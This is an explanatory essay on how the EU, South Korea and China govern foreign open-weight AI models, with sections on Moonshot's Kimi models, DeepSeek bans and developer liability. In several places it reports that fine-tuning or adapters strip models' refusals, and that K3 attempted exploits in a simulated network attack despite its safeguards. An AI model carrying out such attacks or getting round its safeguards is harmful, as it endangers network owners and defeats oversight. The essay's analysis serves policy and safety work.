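An inspector who suspects that the retailer's recruitment tool is unfair can visit the retailer and question the vendor. This is harder with a model that a company on another continent has posted online. The company may have no office in the inspector's country, and it cannot withdraw copies already downloaded. American vehicle law makes registered importers take over some of a foreign carmaker's duties. The EU gives importers duties for some AI products, but for general-purpose models it relies on the foreign developer and a representative the developer appoints.

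### When a foreign model enters the EU market

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever that provider is based, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model there in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a developer can do this in several ways:

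- It uploads the weights to a public site from which people in the EU can download them.
- It offers remote access through a cloud service or a programming interface.
- It copies the model onto a customer's own computers.
- It builds the model into a chatbot or mobile app that people in the EU can use.

Using a model internally can also count as placing it on the market, if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. A bank that trained its own general-purpose model and used it only to assess loan applications could therefore have placed it on the market without showing it to any customer.

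When Alibaba uploads Qwen to Hugging Face, the guidelines treat Alibaba as the provider and Hugging Face only as the host. A model can also enter the EU inside a product, as when a Brazilian developer supplies a model to a Canadian company, which builds it into a translation app and sells the app in France. The Commission considers the Brazilian developer the provider of a model on the EU market, even if it has never dealt with anyone in Europe. The developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally ruling out use of its model in the EU, including in products meant for sale there. The Canadian company then becomes the model's provider.

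It can be hard to tell whether the duties apply to a model yet. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act. The European Commission accepts that this delay may also cover a version released today, because a provider's later versions usually count as the same model. An outsider may need unpublished training details to tell whether a version is covered.

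### Representatives and importers

A developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market. This duty has applied since August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 54*. The representative checks that the developer has met its obligations and drawn up the technical documentation. It also keeps a copy of the documentation for the authorities for ten years, according to the article's text as reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy. *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* requires the representative to resign and immediately tell the EU's AI Office why if it has reason to believe that the developer is breaking the law.

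The representative gives the authorities an address and someone to question, but cannot change the model. Under the model rules, the Commission can also fine only the provider. A developer with a large European cloud business has a lot to lose from a fine, whereas one with no staff, assets or paying customers in the EU could ignore it. The Commission can order a provider to recall a model, but the provider of an open-weight model can do little more than take down its own download page.

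The AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when discussions are not enough, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. That approach suits developers who respond when the Office contacts them.

For high-risk systems, the Act also requires foreign providers to appoint a representative (Article 22) and places duties on importers (Article 23). An importer is an EU company that puts a system on the EU market under a foreign company's name. Before selling the system, it must check that the provider has carried out the conformity assessment, prepared the documentation, attached the CE mark and appointed a representative. It may not sell the system if it has sufficient reason to think the system breaks the rules. These duties will start along with the rest of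 the high-risk rules.

A distributor in Munich that sells an American recruitment tool under the American brand would be an importer. It would have to check the paperwork but not repeat the tests. If it sold the tool under its own brand, it would become the provider and have to answer for the tests as well. A registered importer of cars in the United States has a heavier duty than the Munich distributor because it has to make each car comply.

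The EU rules on general-purpose models have no importer role. They bind only the provider, according to the Commission's FAQ, so an employer that buys licences for a model already on the EU market does not have to check whether the developer complied.

### What open-source developers need not do

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from preparing technical documentation for the authorities, supplying documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, because the weights do not reveal what a developer trained them on.

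The Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models are transparent. Anyone can examine the weights, and the developer must publish information about the model's architecture and use. That is a good reason to require less documentation but a weaker reason to drop the representative, because an official who doubts the copyright summary of a foreign open model may have nobody in the EU to ask.

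The licence must let anyone obtain, use, alter and redistribute the model. A research-only licence would not qualify, nor would one that requires large companies to negotiate separate terms. Developers may add proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses and sell optional support or a premium version. They lose the exemption if they offer the model only through their own website and show advertisements there.

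"Open-weight" and "open-source" can therefore mean different things in law. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, under a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, according to Forkast. The newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls the licence restrictive. Anyone could download the weights, but whether the exemption applied would depend on the licence's restrictions.

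A model that poses systemic risk loses the exemption whatever its licence. Its developer must appoint a representative and meet extra duties, including reporting serious incidents. Stricter duties make sense for developers of the most powerful models, but a developer may never learn of an incident involving a copy on someone else's server.

### One German company and four ways to use a foreign model

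Suppose a machine-tool maker in Stuttgart wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about its machines. It downloads a foreign open-weight model that poses no systemic risk.

If the company uses the model unchanged, the foreign developer remains the model's provider. The company is the provider of the chatbot and has to make sure customers know they are talking to AI. It does not have to check the developer's copyright policy.

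A company would have more obligations if it used an open-weight model to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use. Once the high-risk rules apply, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must agree in writing what information and help the supplier will give. The European Union exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models. CERRE notes that the requirement for an agreement may draw companies outside high-risk areas into supporting their customers' compliance. It is hard to see how thousands of companies that downloaded a model for free would each get such an agreement from its developer.

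Next, suppose the company fine-tunes the model for a few hours on its repair manuals. This uses far less than a third of the original training computation, so under the guidelines the company does not become the provider of the modified model. The company still answers for the chatbot and the foreign developer for the original model, but nobody has a model provider's duties for the change. That gap is usually harmless with repair manuals, but the same rule would apply if the training had weakened the model's refusals.

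If the company instead trains the model enough to pass the one-third threshold, it becomes the provider of a new model, with duties that cover only its own changes. It needs no representative because it is already in the EU.

The licence may also exclude the EU, as the one for Tencent's Hunyuan models does, along with the United Kingdom and South Korea. If the Stuttgart company put such a model into its chatbot, it would breach the licence and, under the Commission's reasoning, become the model's provider. The guidelines limit a modifier's duties to the modification, but they set no such limit for a company that becomes a provider in this way. The company would have to document how the developer trained the model, without the developer's help. It also could not use the open-source exemption, which requires a licence that lets everyone use the model.

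| What the company does | Provider of the model | The company's duties for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Uses it unchanged | Foreign developer | None |
| Fine-tunes it lightly | Foreign developer, for the original | None |
| Fine-tunes it heavily | The company, for the new model | Document the changes and the added data |
| Uses it although the licence excludes the EU | Probably the company | All of a provider's duties |

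The last row is the least certain. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model or has it developed, and the Stuttgart company did neither. The guidelines also discuss exclusion only for models supplied outside the EU. If people in Stuttgart can download the file from a public site, the developer has arguably supplied it in the EU despite the licence. A developer that wants to rely on the exclusion would be safer if it also blocked European downloads.

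Meta's licence for Llama 4 withholds the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from companies based in the EU, but it lets Europeans use products that contain them. An American company could therefore build a chatbot on Llama 4 and sell it in Germany. Meta would probably remain the provider, because it has not excluded the use of its model in products for the EU.

A customer who suffers harm can seek compensation from the Stuttgart company in all four cases. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and the company as the manufacturer of its chatbot. If a finished product comes from a manufacturer outside the EU, an injured person can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. Product liability law makes someone in the EU liable for compensation, whereas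 the AI Act's rules on models mostly provide the authorities with a contact.

### Foreign models in South Korea and China

South Korea also requires some foreign AI companies to appoint a domestic representative, but it decides which ones by their size. A company must appoint one if it has annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of at least a million daily users in the country. The representative must have an address in South Korea and deals with the government on matters such as safety measures. If the representative breaks the rules while doing this work, the law treats the foreign company as having broken them.

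These thresholds suit hosted services better than downloadable models. A foreign company can count the people who use its app each day, but not those who use a Korean start-up's product built on its open weights. A small foreign laboratory could release a very powerful model without needing a representative in South Korea, whereas the EU would require one if the model posed systemic risk.

China places more responsibility on the company that offers the service. Its 2023 measures on generative AI define a provider as whoever uses the technology to offer a service, including through a programming interface. A company in Shanghai that builds a public chatbot on a foreign open-weight model therefore has to answer for the replies itself. If a service from abroad breaks Chinese law, the internet regulator can have it blocked.

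Chinese officials have also steered companies towards domestic models. A February 2024 technical document required companies that build on another company's model to use one already on file with the authorities. In 2025, Apple chose Alibaba as a partner for AI features on iPhones sold in China. A foreign developer that reaches Chinese users this way gives up much of its control, and the Chinese authorities always have a local company to hold responsible.

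### Bans on particular models

Governments have mostly restricted foreign apps rather than the models behind them. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. South Korea had new downloads of the app suspended in February. DeepSeek restored them in April after changing its privacy practices. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices.

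None of these measures removed the weights from the internet. This mattered little for privacy, because a company that runs the model on its own computers need not send any data to China. Microsoft, for example, was already offering DeepSeek's R1 model on its own servers.

Retraining R1 can change its political answers, though running it locally does not. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. A ban on everything derived from a Chinese model would cover this version too, even though it no longer behaved in the way that worried many critics. An authority would do better to test the version people use.

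### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer has the most control over an open-weight model before publishing it. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the October 2026 successor to K3, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data and reinforcement learning exercises but kept general programming skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

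Tests of the earlier K3 had given good reason for caution. British and American government evaluators tried it on a simulated attack against a company network, and it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average. GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model for such work, completed 11, and the leading American models completed 28.5. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the evaluators concluded K3 was "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

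Moonshot measured the effect of its cuts with a test in which models exploit real software flaws. The scores come from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. They also kept K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's open model, which the full version would have overtaken, so Moonshot achieved its stated aim on this test. But the released model is still far better at hacking than K3. The cuts removed fewer than ten of the 57 points the new version could have gained over K3. Much of its hacking skill probably comes from general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

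One developer's restraint also has little effect if attackers can download a rival's model. A rule for all developers in a country would be more effective, and China may be moving towards one. In October it proposed to ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and to restrict exports of AI tools that find software vulnerabilities. If publishing weights counts as an export, the Chinese government could prevent a release that foreign authorities can only react to. The draft was still open for comment when AsiaOne reported on it.

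### How well built-in safeguards last

Safeguards that developers add through training have generally not lasted in open-weight models. Anyone with the weights can train the model further, and researchers have repeatedly found that modest additional training removes most refusals. Users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident while training for another purpose. Filters outside the model are even easier to avoid, because anyone running their own copy can leave them out.

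Some safeguards are weak even before anyone alters the model. According to NIST, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations during the government evaluation.

It is harder to add knowledge that a model never had. In 2025, researchers from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute filtered material related to biological weapons out of a model's training data. The filtering withstood further training on about 300 million tokens of such text, far more than other safeguards had withstood, but the model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Filtering works best for specialised knowledge that the model does not need for anything else, which helps explain why Moonshot's cuts removed only part of K3.1 Pro's ability.

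Behaviour standards are hard to apply to open-weight models because a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests covers only the original version, run with the laboratory's settings. An authority can learn more by having specialists train a copy as a likely modifier would and then repeating the test. If the model refuses 98% of dangerous requests before this training and 20% afterwards, the authority should base its decision about the release on the 20% figure.

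### Hosting sites, modifiers and deployers

Once a model is released, hosting sites can remove it within minutes, faster than most governments can act. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, they must let people report illegal content, and they can become liable if they know about it and fail to act promptly. Berlin's data protection commissioner used this law in June 2025 to report the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google. However, hosting sites cannot test everything people upload. Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million models.

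Removal also does not affect existing copies. Its effect depends partly on file size. AI Singapore's version of Qwen fits on a laptop's hard drive, so people can easily pass it on. Forkast puts K3 at 1.4 terabytes. Just holding the weights would take at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so most people who use K3 will rent access from a cloud company. An authority can find these companies and require them to run filters and respond to reports of misuse. A criminal group or foreign government with enough chips could still run K3 without using a cloud company.

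Whoever modifies a model usually knows best what has changed, and an identifiable company can reasonably be expected to test its own version. But many modifiers publish under pseudonyms and, unlike sellers of illegal engine software, have no sales records that authorities could use.

Deployers are often the easiest to find because they have customers. The Stuttgart company can test its chatbot on the questions its customers ask, limit what it does and switch it off. The foreign developer knows none of these customers and may not know the chatbot exists. It therefore makes sense to hold the local company responsible for ordinary errors and missing disclosures.

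This does much less to prevent deliberate misuse. Someone who wants to attack a network will not test a model for compliance or read its instructions for use. For that risk, the developer's decisions before release matter most, followed by those of the companies that host the model.

### Should developers answer for modified copies?

The EU already holds developers responsible for some foreseeable misuse. The AI Act's ban on sexual images made without consent can apply to a general image generator that produces them "without requiring significant technical modification". The provider's safeguards must account for foreseeable ways around them, though the law makes allowances for open-source developers, who have less control over their systems.

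The law leaves open what counts as a significant modification. Suppose someone publishes an adapter that removes an image generator's refusals, and a user with no technical knowledge installs it with two clicks. The change takes little effort or computation, but its effect is large. If authorities call it insignificant, developers of open models will need safeguards that survive such adapters. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* advises providers to prioritise training data filtering and classifiers that check requests and results. Only the effects of the filtering necessarily stay with the downloaded weights.

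California considered a broader duty in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care that neither the models nor modified versions of them posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The original developer would have remained responsible for a fine-tuned copy unless someone spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning. The governor vetoed the bill.

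One argument for holding developers liable is that they can often prevent harm at the lowest cost. Suppose filtering the training data costs $2 million and reduces the chance of a $100 million disaster from 10% to 5%. The filtering is worthwhile because it prevents an expected $5 million of harm. But a developer that will never have to pay for the disaster has no financial reason to spend the $2 million. Without developer liability, victims would also receive nothing if the person who misused the model could not be found or could not pay.

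Developers can also foresee that people may remove a model's refusals, because people have already done this to many open models. Manufacturers in other industries already have to design for foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.

Opponents reply that almost any modification is foreseeable in general terms. A developer knows that somebody will retrain its model for crime, but not who, how or when, and it cannot fix copies it does not control. A large company could perhaps insure against the risk, but AI Singapore gives its models away and could hardly pay for every harm done with models downloaded hundreds of thousands of times. It might stop publishing them, and developers in the region would then lose models that work in their languages.

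Open models also have security benefits that a court would not credit to the developer. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect and repair their own software, including old systems that get little attention. If the developer has to pay for the attacks but earns nothing from the repairs, it may withhold models that do more good than harm.

It may also be hard to prove who caused the damage. If an attacker retrained a model on their own hacking data, a court would have to decide how much the original model contributed. Comparing the two versions would help, but only if investigators could obtain the attacker's copy.

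A duty of reasonable care seems more workable than holding developers liable for every modified copy. A court could ask whether the developer tested the effects of common modifications, removed dangerous material where practical, and delayed the release if the results were bad. Moonshot's comparison of two versions is useful evidence for this, but it would be more informative if the company had also measured how much hacking ability returned after retraining. A developer that had done all this would not be liable just because someone later found a new way to misuse the model.

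Even a moderate duty is hard to enforce against a developer with no assets in the country. It could also lead more developers to exclude the EU from their licences. Criminals would ignore the exclusion, while companies like the one in Stuttgart would have to find another model or take on duties they could not meet.
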